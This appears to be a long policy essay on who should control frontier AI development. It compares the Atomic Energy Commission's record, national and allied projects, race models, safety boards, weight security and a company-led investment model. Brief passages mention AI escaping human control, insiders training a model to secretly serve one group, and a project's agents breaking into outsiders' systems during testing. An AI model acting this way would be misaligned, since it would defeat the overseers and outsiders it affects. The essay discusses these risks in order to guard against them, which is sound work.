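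The experiments on people are harder to excuse. Between 1945 and 1947, doctors working for the bomb program injected 18 hospital patients with plutonium to learn how the body retains and excretes it, and most of the patients did not know what they were getting. An AEC memorandum of April 1947 told officials to release no document on human experiments that "might have adverse effect on public opinion or result in legal suits", a reason unrelated to Soviet espionage. It took until the 1990s for a newspaper to identify some of the patients and for a presidential committee to investigate.

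This part of the atomic record applies fairly directly to AI. If a classified project's agents broke into outsiders' systems, officials would have to decide, as OpenAI did in 2026, whether to tell the owners. The officials could lawfully withhold the information on grounds that no company can use.

### Promoter and regulator

In the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, the U.S. Congress declared that atomic energy has peaceful as well as military uses, and it let private companies own and run power reactors under AEC licenses. The government still owned the fuel for another ten years. Companies hesitated because no insurer would cover the full cost of a major accident, so in 1957 Congress capped their liability and promised to pay part of the damages.

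The AEC now made weapons, promoted nuclear power, and judged the safety of the reactors it was promoting. Hassell (2023), in *Atomic Energy Commission (AEC)*, writes that many critics thought this combination made it a less diligent regulator than it should have been. Its handling of accident estimates supports that criticism. In 1957 the AEC published an estimate that a severe reactor accident might kill 3,400 people. By 1965 its experts had calculated that an accident at one of the larger reactors then planned could kill as many as 45,000, and the AEC kept that result from the public until 1973.

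Congress abolished the AEC the next year and split its work between two agencies. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over reactor safety, and the Energy Research and Development Administration took over weapons and research (U.S. Department of Energy, 2025).

The Atomic Energy Commission had no shareholders, so the profit motive cannot explain its leniency on safety. Congress had told it to make nuclear technology succeed, which gave it a reason to play down the dangers. A government AI project would have the same conflict of interest unless someone outside it judged whether its models were safe.

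### The case for a government AI project

The best-known proposals for a government AI project are based on national security concerns. In 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to artificial general intelligence (AGI) (quoted in Katzke and Futerman, 2024, *The Manhattan Trap*). AGI usually means AI that matches people at every kind of intellectual work.

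In his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024), the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that superintelligence would give its owner a military advantage comparable only to that of nuclear weapons, and that startups can neither protect it from Chinese spies nor be trusted to command it. He expected some form of government project by 2027 or 2028, which the laboratories and cloud companies would join more or less voluntarily, through contracts like those between defense manufacturers and the Pentagon. This arrangement would resemble General Electric's contract work at Hanford more than a government seizure of the companies.

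Taimur Baig, chief economist of the bank DBS, and Anthony Annett, formerly of the International Monetary Fund, made a broader case in May 2026 for nationalizing parts of the industry. According to *Who should own AI?* (Khanna, 2026), they compare AI with nuclear power, which states control because it can produce both energy and weapons. They worry that a handful of firms will turn their economic power into political power. They also argue that it is fair for the public to claim some of the returns, because the models were built with publicly funded research and data that everyone generated.

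Khanna replies that a government can fence off a reactor and count its uranium, whereas AI is code and know-how that has already spread to universities, open repositories and laptops. This is a strong objection to nationalizing AI in general, but a much weaker one to nationalizing the newest models, whose weights are usually kept on their developer's own servers. Khanna concedes that the nuclear comparison partly holds for those models, but he expects state ownership to make frontier AI slower and less capable as well as safer. Someone worried mainly about racing might accept that tradeoff if Chinese laboratories slowed down too. A tax could address fairness by sharing the returns without giving officials any power over the models.

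### One Western project or several

Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (Forethought, 2024), which they describe as a rough research note, gives the most direct comparison of a single Western project, closely tied to the US government, with several competing ones, starting with their effects on racing.

Merging the Western laboratories would reduce competition between them, but perhaps by less than it seems, because teams within the project might still race each other, as Los Alamos and Livermore did. Regulation could also slow separate companies without merging them. And competition sometimes improves safety, since rivals scrutinize each other's systems and publish safety research to look responsible. The record from 2026 is mixed. OpenAI took only days to match Anthropic's promise to admit outside evaluators, but Anthropic weakened its pledge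 to pause because it feared falling behind.

The effect on the race with China is harder to predict. Pooling the West's chips in one project could lengthen the American lead, and a long lead would let the United States slow down when development becomes dangerous. But Hadshar and Davidson point out that a single project would probably be more bureaucratic and less inventive. China might also centralize, perhaps more efficiently, or try to hold the United States back by blockading Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made. And if the government justifies the project by the need to beat China, it will find a pause hard to defend, however long its lead.

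### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small mathematical model that helps show when a longer lead makes the leader more careful. In the model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

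A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures hostility. If *e* is 0, the team does not mind who wins, and if *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

Suppose all the teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead of the second team by *D*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the second team can overtake it only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − *D*. Winning this way is worth about *s* − *D* to the second team, because that is the probability that its AI will work. Letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). So the second team has no reason to undercut the leader if *s*(1 − *e*) is at least *s* − *D*, which simplifies to *s* ≤ *D*/*e*. The leader can therefore choose a safety level of *D*/*e*, up to a maximum of 1, without being overtaken.

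Here is what could happen if the American laboratories merged and their lead over China doubled, using invented numbers:

| Situation | Lead *D* | Hostility *e* | Safety *D*/*e* | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate laboratories | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| Merged, hostility unchanged | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 20% |
| Merged, hostility doubled | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 60% |

In the last row, the merger achieves nothing because hostility grew as fast as the lead. Armstrong and colleagues are more hopeful about mergers. They recommend encouraging teams to merge because a race between fewer teams is usually safer and joint projects build trust. But their reasoning applies to the teams that join, and the danger in the last row comes from a rival left outside.

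The model does give some support to the idea that a merger lengthens the lead. If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and some maximum *μ*, the average gap between the best and second-best of *n* teams is *μ*/(*n* + 1). This gap doubles when five teams become two, as when four American laboratories merge and face one Chinese competitor. Amodei's estimates of the gaps between developers also support the idea, since the closest rivals are American and a merger would remove them as competitors without making anyone faster.

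Armstrong and colleagues also find, surprisingly, that more information can raise the risk of disaster. With two teams, *e* = 1 and *μ* = 1, the chance of disaster is 50 percent if nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, and about 67 percent if everybody knows every team's capability. A secretive state project would not get the lower risk, because it would know its own strength, and in this example the risk is also 67 percent when teams know only their own capability. Secrecy also makes it harder to build trust.

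The model assumes that all teams are equally hostile to one another and choose their safety levels at once rather than adjusting them over years. It also assumes that nobody can steal a rival's work or bomb its data centers. It treats the merged team like any other, although in practice that team would have more chips and perhaps more bureaucracy. Commenters on LessWrong's *AI arms race* suggested adding a government regulator, and pointed out that some precautions make a system work better, so safety would not always slow a team down.

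The model leaves out what the winner does after the race, which is its worst omission for comparing kinds of control. In the model, a project whose AI works perfectly and then helps a president cancel elections is a complete success for the team that built it. The model is therefore informative about racing but not about power concentration, where Hadshar and Davidson see the greatest danger.

### Security and power in a single project

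On security, a single project would have fewer systems to protect and could rely on the government's best defenses, but it would also be a more tempting target. Hadshar and Davidson think rivals might attack it earlier and harder, and that a very large project could have so many people and buildings that it offered more ways in than several small ones. They conclude that centralization is more likely to stop less capable thieves than to stop China, which has the resources to keep trying and would have a stronger motive. The government could instead provide or require strong security at several companies. RAND's highest security level seems to require a partnership with government, but companies could form one without merging. However, protecting five sites to that standard would presumably cost more than protecting one.

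They are most worried about concentration of power. With no competing Western project, few outsiders would have the expertise or the incentive to expose wrongdoing. The rest of the world would probably get worse access to advanced AI, since nobody would be competing to sell it. Because there is only one president, a single project would also be more closely tied to the White House than any one of several companies could be. With few independent experts in a position to notice, insiders might find it easier to train an AI that secretly served one person or group. At the extreme, a small group could use the project to seize power permanently.

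Letting many companies adapt and sell the project's models, or barring the project from political lobbying, could reduce these risks. But a government can reverse such rules, whereas a company facing competitors has to sell its products to survive. Hadshar and Davidson had seen no plan that would reliably stop a project from ignoring the checks on it once it became powerful enough.

The Atomic Energy Commission's history is good evidence about secrecy in a government AI project. It is weak evidence about the risk of a coup, even though the atomic monopoly never threatened American elections, because AI might be able to read citizens' messages and do the work of officials and soldiers who would otherwise refuse an order. Nuclear weapons can do neither.

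They tentatively conclude that centralizing would probably do more harm than good, because it would concentrate power, and they urge anyone who is very confident in centralizing to be less so. They put the risk of catastrophe from AI that escapes human control below 10 percent, and acknowledge that someone who thinks it much higher might reasonably accept more risk of tyranny to reduce it. They also say their conclusion depends on governments being able to regulate several companies well. Two years after the note appeared, Washington was still relying mostly on voluntary testing and a voluntary accord, so centralizing should perhaps be compared with a less orderly private industry than they had in mind.

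Hadshar and Davidson reject the common claim that centralization is inevitable and should therefore start early. Rising training costs favor fewer projects, but two can survive if the market is worth more than twice the cost of one. A company that pulled far ahead by using AI to improve AI would be a serious danger, but a government could require it to sell access cheaply, or to sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computation. They also sketch a hybrid compromise in which a central project does only the safety tests and the first, most expensive stage of training, and private companies do the rest.

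### A race that might defeat itself

Katzke and Futerman accept two premises held by supporters of a national race to superintelligence, and argue that these premises make the race too dangerous to run. One is that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, enough to overcome even a rival's nuclear deterrent. The other is that governments understand this and act above all to survive.

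If both are true, China would have strong reason to attack American data centers or chip factories before the project was finished. China might not attack if it had not noticed the importance of superintelligence, but then there would be no race to win. The United States could try to hide the project, but the energy use and construction would be hard to conceal. China might also hold back because it expected to win, but then the United States would not have the comfortable lead that was supposed to leave time for safety. Successful espionage would erase that lead, and preventing espionage would give China more reason to use force.

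Even if the United States overcame these obstacles, a system able to defeat every army could also defeat the country that built it if its operators lost control. A decisive advantage would also require a sudden jump in ability, since rivals could match gradual gains, and a sudden jump would leave little time to check that methods of control still work. If the operators did keep control, they would have the same advantage over other Americans as over foreigners.

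Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma. In their illustration, each side gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets nothing. Each country therefore prefers to hold back as long as it expects the other to do so. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each would do better by racing regardless of what the other did.

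This result depends largely on the payoffs chosen. With these payoffs, a country should hold back if it thinks the chance that the other will is more than one in nine. If mutual restraint were worth only 3, it would need to think the other country more likely than not to hold back. And a government that expected to survive the race and win would value racing alone at much more than 2, perhaps more than mutual restraint, which would bring back the prisoner's dilemma. In Katzke and Futerman's example of how this can happen, a government that sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of its own system, and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if it does not, will go ahead.

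Restraint therefore depends on verification. Katzke and Futerman are optimistic because they think a superintelligence project would look very different from ordinary commercial AI. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) is more cautious in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*. Inspectors can measure how far a plant has enriched its uranium, but a data center keeps no physical trace of which computations it has run. She wants a national laboratory to develop better methods, including controls built into the chips. One research group thinks that 18 months of concentrated work could produce a convincing prototype, while RAND expects such technology to take several years to develop and deploy.

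If Beijing believed that a private American company was close to a decisive weapon, it would have much the same reason to stop the company as it would to stop a government project. But a declared government project would remove any doubt about military intentions. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *AI race* also argues that a race between governments could make war between great powers more likely than a race between firms would.

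### Safeguards for a government project

Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether the United States should centralize AGI development. She draws on interviews with experts in AI safety and governance to propose seven ways to make such a project less dangerous if it happens. Several of these would correct faults of the atomic program.

Her rules for stopping are the most detailed. Any member of the technical staff could halt a training run immediately by telling one designated colleague, whom the project would keep away from the model so that it could not manipulate them. Toyota gives its factory workers a similar power to stop the production line. A longer pause would need a written justification, possibly within an hour, and then approval from increasingly senior people, ending with a board. Going ahead would be much harder than stopping. The team would have to show with evidence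 that the next step was safe, and a supermajority of the board would have to agree. This would be required before and after the first stage of training, before any internal use, and whenever the model was to receive new access.

These rules would have covered internal tests like the one that led to the Hugging Face break-in. Under her scheme, one engineer could have stopped it in June, but only if that engineer had been worried about it.

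The board would consist of civilian experts, and Congress would make its decisions binding, whereas Oppenheimer's committee could only advise. One model is the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees safety at nuclear weapons sites. The president appoints its five members with the Senate's consent, and no more than three may belong to the same party. Staff who disagreed with a safety decision could take the matter to a panel, as they can at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and a stand-in could argue their case to keep them anonymous. Hastings-Woodhouse would also separate the people who estimate China's progress from those building the AI. Some Manhattan Project scientists later believed that exaggerated reports of German and Soviet progress had made them accept too much risk.

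A single project's one real advantage here is that it can set its own thresholds for pausing without worrying that a less careful American company will overtake it. But she concedes that nobody yet knows how to prove that models much more capable than today's are safe, so a project that followed her rules would have to pause, possibly for a long time. A government that had founded the project to beat China would be under great pressure to change the rules instead.

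Her proposals mostly don't cover power concentration, though she does want a plan for a coup attempted from inside the project, which might involve an emergency shutdown or military intervention. The plan would help against a rogue director, but much less against a president, who commands the military and would appoint the board. The board's independence isn't guaranteed either. In June 2025 President Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, without giving a cause. An international project is one possible answer, and Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* favors one partly because it could keep the leading country from becoming a dictatorship.

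### Public ownership for democratic reasons

Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders want public ownership for almost the opposite reasons. Their essay on Schneier on Security proposes national laboratories if investors abandon OpenAI and Anthropic, and beating China is not part of the argument. They think both companies began with promises to serve humanity and then gave in to market pressure. In their view, public owners could make the models open and transparent, keep advertisers from influencing the answers, train only on properly licensed data, and save money and energy by ending the duplicate training runs of competing companies.

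Their plan would split each company in two. Research and product development would become something like a national laboratory, overseen by Congress, which already manages about $200 billion of research and development. The data centers would operate like water or electricity utilities, with local or regional owners and regulated rates. Switzerland, Spain and Singapore already run public AI laboratories, though none of them competes with the largest American developers.

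One practical weakness is staffing. Schneier and Sanders would pay researchers like civil servants and let those who objected leave. That might work after a crash, when private employers had less to offer, but while investors value AI companies as highly as they did in November 2026, many of the best researchers would go to a competitor. The AEC avoided this problem by leaving its scientists on the payrolls of companies and universities.

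The democratic case also conflicts with the security case. Aschenbrenner wants government control to prevent theft of the models, while Schneier and Sanders want it so that the public can see them. Schneier and Sanders can put openness first because they regard AGI as a fanciful goal. If they are wrong, a publicly owned laboratory would come under the same pressure as the AEC. Congress told the AEC in 1946 both to guard atomic secrets and to encourage the free exchange of ideas, and the patients who received plutonium did not learn the truth for more than forty years.

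## A joint project of allied governments and companies

In September 2024, Belfield proposed that the United States, its allies and the leading Western companies train the most capable models together. This partnership is the last and most ambitious of his four proposed institutions. He argues explicitly that such a hybrid would do better than leaving the work to the companies or a single government.

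People often call this idea a "CERN for AI", after the European physics laboratory whose member states share the cost of particle accelerators. Belfield accepts the argument for sharing costs but thinks the comparison fails on security. CERN does basic science and can work with its members' rivals, but frontier models have military uses, and a project that admitted China would invite espionage. He instead compares his proposed partnership to the F-35 fighter jet, which Lockheed Martin builds for the United States with money and parts from allied countries.

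### What each party would bring

The US government would secure land, permits and electricity for the data centers, and its security agencies would guard them. The allies would contribute money and, more importantly, their part of the chip supply. The Dutch company ASML makes machines that advanced chip factories depend on, and TSMC in Taiwan runs the most important of those factories. Other suppliers are in Japan and South Korea. Britain and Canada have AI researchers, and Canada, France and Scandinavia have cheap industrial power.

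The companies would bring private capital and the engineers who already know how to train frontier models. Belfield wants them to join willingly and make a profit, because buying them out would cost trillions and seizing them would lead to long lawsuits.

His argument from cost looks weaker than it did in 2024. He expected a frontier cluster to cost hundreds of billions of dollars by about 2030, enough to make even the largest company hesitate. But *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) reports that forecasters expected American companies to spend more than $300 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025 alone. The companies now need the allies' chips, power and researchers more than their money.

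Those resources also give the allies bargaining power. If Washington shut them out, they could withhold supplies or start a project without it. Belfield calls a project without the United States a poor second best, partly because the East Asian allies rely on American military protection. Abecassis and colleagues, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, recommend that "bridge powers" start one by pooling their data centers, data and staff. Bridge powers are countries with strong AI research but too little computing power to reach the frontier alone. They could draw on a large pool of talent, since 87 of the 100 most-cited machine learning researchers come from or work outside the United States and China. But the United States controls about 75 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, compared with about 5 percent for the European Union. The partnership would also have to buy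 most of its chips from American companies, so Washington could slow the project down whenever it wanted.

### From a pilot to a single project

Belfield's partnership would grow in five phases. Governments would start by agreeing on members, funding, private partners and a site. They would also promise to buy the next generation of AI chips before it is made, because companies have already ordered the current one. In the pilot, the partnership would build a cluster, probably in the United States, and train one frontier model with unusually thorough risk assessments. People in the member countries could then use the model over the internet, or the partnership could give its weights to licensed companies and agencies in each country.

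If the pilot succeeded, the members would buy newer chips and train a larger model, deciding every year or two whether to continue. CERN grew this way, one accelerator at a time, which spared its members a huge commitment at the start.

In the fourth phase, the partnership would absorb the remaining private and national projects. Belfield says this would not mean banning private training. Instead, for a set period, chipmakers would sell their best chips to the partnership first, and perhaps eventually only to the partnership. But a company without those chips cannot train at the frontier, so the difference from a ban is mostly legal. Belfield concedes that going from about four frontier projects to about one would concentrate power, and he wants strong oversight by Congress and the courts.

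The last phase covers agreements with adversaries. China would stay outside the partnership, but the members could show it redacted risk assessments and perhaps admit inspectors, as the United States and Russia did under their nuclear arms treaties. Belfield thinks a project with many members would struggle to hide a training run, so its evidence would be more believable than a single government's word.

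### Seven properties, three kinds of project

Belfield ranks a private project, a national project and an allied partnership on seven properties. A rank of 1 is best.

| Property | Private | National | Allied partnership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | 3: a company decides for everyone and may not share the benefits | 2: one country decides for everyone | 1: several elected governments take part |
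| Secure | 3: weaker protection than states have | 1: strictest rules for staff, buildings and networks | 2: better than a company, but spies have more partners to target |
| Safe | 3: market pressure, and outsiders bear some of the harm | 2: pressure to gain a national advantage | 1: one site and several decision-makers |
| Non-adversarial | 2: companies race one another | 3: other states race in response | 1: a clear lead, and rivals are easier to reassure |
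| Peaceful | 2: no separate reason | 3: rivals may feel threatened and use force | 1: partners make a secret attack hard to plan |
| Not prone to misuse | 2: too few safeguards | 3: a government could use it to undermine democracy | 1: several decision-makers |
| Feasible | 1: several exist already | 2: no separate reason | 3: "questions" that he leaves mostly open |

Belfield's "non-adversarial" row corresponds to the test of racing. His "not prone to misuse" row covers abuse by whoever runs the project, including attempts to erode democracy from within, so it corresponds to power concentration. His "secure" row covers harm by outsiders, but only when they steal the model. No row covers a paying customer who uses a model to write malware. With the rows matched this way, the allied partnership ranks first on racing and power concentration and second on misuse, behind the national project.

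The ranks add up to 16 for private, 16 for national and 10 for allied, which puts the allied partnership first. The gap doesn't show how much better it is, because ranks give only the order of the options, not the distance between them. The totals also count other states' fear twice, because the "non-adversarial" and "peaceful" rows both depend largely on how frightened those states would be.

The other six properties matter only if somebody builds the project, so feasibility should not be added to them in a sum. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a successful allied partnership is worth 80, private development is worth 50, and a failed attempt that leaves a purely American project is worth 40. Trying is then worthwhile only if the chance of success is above one in four. If a failed attempt merely returned everyone to private development, any chance of success would justify trying. The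 case for trying therefore depends heavily on what would follow a failed attempt.

The ranking also cannot separate the effect of including allies from the effect of including companies, because it leaves out a partnership between one government and its own companies. It omits a company-led model under government oversight too, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom favors. Belfield's reasons suggest that the joint project's advantages come mostly from the allies. The elected governments provide legitimacy, the allied chip supply lengthens the lead, and foreign partners would notice preparations for an attack. Companies would notice too, but they mostly add money, skill and fewer lawsuits. These are reasons to think the project feasible, but it ranks last on feasibility. The table is therefore better evidence for bringing in other governments than for mixing public and private control.

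The allied project's ranking as the best option for peace is also open to doubt. Belfield wants the partnership to have a lead large enough to give it time to be careful, but Beijing would see a coalition of its neighbors and rivals buying up the world's best chips. He admits that adversaries could feel threatened. In Armstrong and colleagues' model of the race, a larger lead does not improve safety if hostility grows at the same rate.

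### Who would decide

Belfield ranks the allied partnership first on safety and on misuse, partly because it has several decision-makers. But he worries that unanimity, one vote per country, and votes weighted by contribution would each lead to deadlock or leave the United States outvoted. He thinks the US government would more likely make the decisions alone, after notifying or consulting its partners. An ally or company that disagreed could complain or leave.

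An ally's threat to leave is strong early on, while the United States still needs its chips. The threat weakens once the partnership has trained a powerful model, because the main cluster is on American soil and a departing ally cannot take back what it contributed. The ally could still refuse to supply the next generation of chips. But if several partners left after the fourth phase, this would leave a national project that had already absorbed its competitors, and Belfield ranks a national project last on power concentration.

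The F-35 program shows how unequal such a partnership can be. Turkey helped pay for the jet and made parts for it, but in 2019 the United States announced that it was expelling Turkey from the program for buying a Russian air-defense system.

In Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, the philosopher William MacAskill proposes a project in which the partners have real votes. He models it on Intelsat, which the United States and other countries founded in 1964 to run communications satellites. The project's founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Taiwan and China could join later. Members would agree to ban frontier training outside the project.

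The United States would have 52 percent of the votes, enough to settle routine matters alone. Choosing the company that builds the AI, deploying a model, or releasing its weights would take two-thirds of the votes. The other eight founders would hold 15 percent, so if every share carried a vote, the nine founders together would have 67 percent, just enough to make these decisions. Releasing a model would therefore require the consent of both the United States and some other members, a requirement Belfield's version lacks.

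Half of the computing power would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches for the data centers. As a precaution, any one country could then shut them down, while a release would need the agreement of many. MacAskill doubts that the United States would accept this, and suggests a milder version in which each country could destroy only its own share of the chips. Each founder would also hold an encrypted piece of the weights. This protects the stored copy, but the weights must be brought together for the model to run.

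Companies could buy shares in MacAskill's project and win the contract to develop AGI, much as General Electric ran the plutonium works at Hanford, but they would have no votes, so the project is closer to control by nine states than to a hybrid. MacAskill is tentative about the plan because he likes the breathing space that a monopoly would give but fears bureaucracy and concentrated power. He has become more hesitant since he first wrote the proposal, partly because he now thinks it more likely that ordinary commercial incentives will make AI do what people intend.

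### The F-35 as a precedent

Belfield acknowledges that the F-35 program is notorious for overruns, and the estimated cost of developing and buying the jets has risen since he wrote. The Pentagon's first estimate, in 2001, was $233 billion, according to *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2025), an audit by the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal spending for Congress. The estimate rose to $396 billion in 2012 and $485 billion in 2023. It is now about $536 billion, according to Breaking Defense's *F-35 lifetime price tag dips beneath $2 trillion* (2026), though the expected cost over the jet's whole life has fallen from $2.06 trillion to $1.93 trillion. These figures include inflation, which accounts for part of the rise.

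Belfield gives the F-35's initial research and development cost as $400 billion and compares it with the price of a frontier AI cluster. That figure is close to the 2012 estimate for the whole purchase, which included $55 billion for development. Even now, development accounts for only $106.6 billion, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-35 Price Rising due to New Upgrades, Inflation, More*. The F-35 is therefore a precedent for governments spending hundreds of billions over several decades on thousands of finished aircraft, not for spending that much on research within a few years.

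The delays matter more for AI. The F-35's original development program ended in March 2024, more than a decade late. Lockheed delivered 110 jets that year, and GAO found that every one was late, by an average of 238 days, or nearly eight months. Amodei estimates that American models lead Chinese ones by no more than six to twelve months in most cases. A partnership that delivered on the F-35's schedule could therefore lose most of the lead that was supposed to give it time to be careful.

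The program also shows what can happen when a government depends on one supplier. GAO's *F-35 Sustainment* (2026) reports that the share of time in which an F-35 could fly at least one of its missions fell from 67 percent in fiscal 2021 to 44 percent in fiscal 2025. The Pentagon had been paying Lockheed bonuses to improve readiness and the supply of parts. According to Marine Corps Times' *Only 1 in 4 F-35s is fully mission capable, GAO finds* (2026), the company received more than $114 million of a possible $269 million from 2020 through 2023, while both measures generally stagnated or worsened. In 19 of 39 periods, the Pentagon's program office and the company raised the recorded readiness rate to allow for problems outside the company's control. Auditors estimated that Lockheed would have earned about half as much in bonuses without those adjustments.

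Some of the adjustments may have been fair, but the buyer and the seller assessed the work together, and both wanted the program to look successful. An AI partnership would face the same temptation when reviewing its own safety tests, and after the fourth phase there would be no competitor to compare it with.

The F-35 comparison partly supports Belfield's plan. About 20 nations fly more than 1,200 of the jets, so the program did bind allies to a shared American technology. Companies also build data centers far faster than anyone builds fighters. The plan lets members stop after the pilot, though that may be hard for governments that have invested billions and closed their own projects.

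### How well companies protect model weights

The usual scale for weight security comes from a 2024 RAND report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues. Each level describes the attackers a developer's defenses should usually stop. The wording here follows the summary in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025).

| Level | Attackers |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professionals making moderate or untargeted attempts |
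| 3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | Leading cyber-capable institutions, such as state agencies, in their standard operations |
| 5 | The most capable of those institutions, in their top-priority operations |

Even security level 5 (SL5) offers only a plausible defense. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes the attackers at that level as having state infrastructure and expertise years ahead of anything public.

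Belfield wrote that no company had reached level 3. By December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were at level 3 or just below, according to a Financial Times report that cited two people familiar with the matter. Reuters could not verify the report, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. Brianna Rosen, a former National Security Council official who has studied both companies' security, said on the record that neither was fully at level 3. Anthropic admitted in its August risk report that its defenses would not stop sophisticated insiders or government hackers using advanced techniques, and said that no leading developer had reached the required level, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026).

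The companies' stated security goals were modest too. Anthropic's 2025 standard covered state-sponsored hackers only if they used broad, untargeted techniques, according to passages quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). Google DeepMind only recommended security levels, from 2 to about 4, and AI Lab Watch found no mechanism to hold the company to them.

RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) lists 262 controls that a developer could put in place within six to 12 months, which suggests that the gap exists partly because developers have given security low priority. As of December 2025, there was no confirmed public case of anyone stealing a model's weights, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. That is only mildly reassuring, because a competent spy would try to leave no evidence.

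Belfield is right, then, to rank private security last. Levels 4 and 5 would require intrusive vetting, travel restrictions, and work in windowless rooms without personal devices. Companies would lose staff and speed, and he thinks none will accept that unless the government also requires it of their competitors and helps them all. But a government could impose the same rules on separate companies, so the case for a joint project has to rest on reasons other than security.

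A joint project might even weaken its own security. Many secure government sites employ only citizens, but that rule would exclude foreign researchers, who are one of the main things the allies have to offer. Klaus Fuchs, who passed atomic secrets to the Soviet Union, came to the Manhattan Project as a refugee with British citizenship, though several of the other spies were American. Belfield's option of giving weights to licensed companies abroad is probably more dangerous. He compares it to a central plant that ships enriched uranium to power stations monitored by inspectors, but a thief can copy weights without anything going missing.

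Securing a model's weights does not fully protect its capabilities. In September 2026 three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and the FBI, warned that Chinese companies were distilling American frontier models, which means collecting a model's answers and training another model on them. *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026) reports that attackers also try to learn how the model reasons. Any joint project that sold access to its models would face the same problem.

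### One joint training run, many competing products

Hadshar and Davidson's compromise would give the central project a much smaller role. Training has two main stages. In pre-training, a model learns to predict enormous amounts of text, which takes months on a huge computing cluster. In post-training, developers teach it to follow instructions, use tools and complete tasks. The central project would pre-train the model, test it for catastrophic dangers, and do only the post-training needed for those two jobs. More than five companies would then adapt the model, test it for particular uses, and sell access to it.

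Only the central project could scale up pre-training, so Western companies could not race each other to build bigger base models, though they would still race in post-training and China would still be a rival. The arrangement would also limit the concentration of power, because the project could not sell products, charge monopoly prices or spend its profits on lobbying, and customers who disliked one company's terms could go to another. Abecassis and colleagues propose a similar division for their bridge powers and compare the shared model to a public utility that lets private firms specialize.

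It is uncertain whether anyone could keep the project to its limits. The project would hold the base model and would need to build AI research agents for its own work, so a government that decided to ignore the limits would already have most of what it needed to make a finished system.

The division also leaves companies with the stage that worried them most in 2026. Much of the work that OpenAI and Anthropic paused that summer was reinforcement learning, which is part of post-training. Under this plan, five or more competitors would be doing it at the same time, each eager to launch first. The project could put safety conditions in the license, but someone would have to inspect the companies during training as well as before release.

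Security depends on where the companies do their work. If each one received the weights, thieves could choose the weakest of five or more targets, and the project could not reliably recall a model that proved dangerous. If the companies adapted the model on the project's servers, the project would have only one copy to guard and could cut off a reckless company within minutes. It could also use that power against a company that had displeased the government.

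## A company-led model under government oversight

Belfield's ranking omits the arrangement closest to today's, in which companies build the most capable models and a government sets limits on them. Bostrom (2025) develops that arrangement into a plan in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*. Companies would build AGI, investors anywhere in the world could buy shares in them, and the host government would oversee the work and promise not to seize it. He offers the plan mainly for comparison with more radical ones, and says he isn't strongly convinced that it is best.

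### How the model would work

The fullest example is "AGI Corp", a single publicly traded American company whose shareholders would include individuals, pension funds, charities and foreign governments. Even rival governments could invest, perhaps up to 20 percent for any one country. The board would meet more often than most boards and have its own resources for checking on managers. The US government could help the company win by subsidizing it, keeping advanced chips from its competitors, and letting it buy those competitors without an antitrust suit. In another version, several companies would compete and the government would favor none of them. Bostrom does not choose between the two versions.

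AGI Corp would decide what to build, whom to sell it to and on what terms. The government could block a product it thought unsafe, halt work on more advanced models until the company met its standards, and insist on vetting technical staff. Bostrom wants the government to promise, preferably in laws and treaties, not to nationalize the company, tax it punitively or force foreign shareholders to sell.

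Investors might not believe such promises, so he suggests ways to discourage breaking them. The company could keep some of its data centers and model weights abroad. Foreign governments could also hold remote kill switches. Each government would regularly send a signed message, and the data centers would run only while enough messages arrived. With nine countries and a minimum of four messages, six countries would have to withhold their messages to shut the data centers down.

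The plan relies on property law because courts have applied it for centuries, whereas a new institution for AGI would be untested. Politicians and wealthy people who owned shares would have a personal reason to defend the company's independence. Rival states could share in the profits instead of having to race for them, though Bostrom concedes this would not make them give up their own projects today.

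### Compared with a state project and an international one

The company would need little public money compared with a new Manhattan Project, and the people who now run AI laboratories would resist it less. Bostrom also thinks it would be fairer, because an American national project would exclude 95.8 percent of the world's population. He supports this with the Gini coefficient, which measures inequality from 0 (everyone has the same) to almost 1 (one person has everything). If all Americans held equal stakes in a national project and nobody else held any, the coefficient would be 0.96. He estimates that the coefficient for the world's stock ownership is between 0.90 and 0.92.

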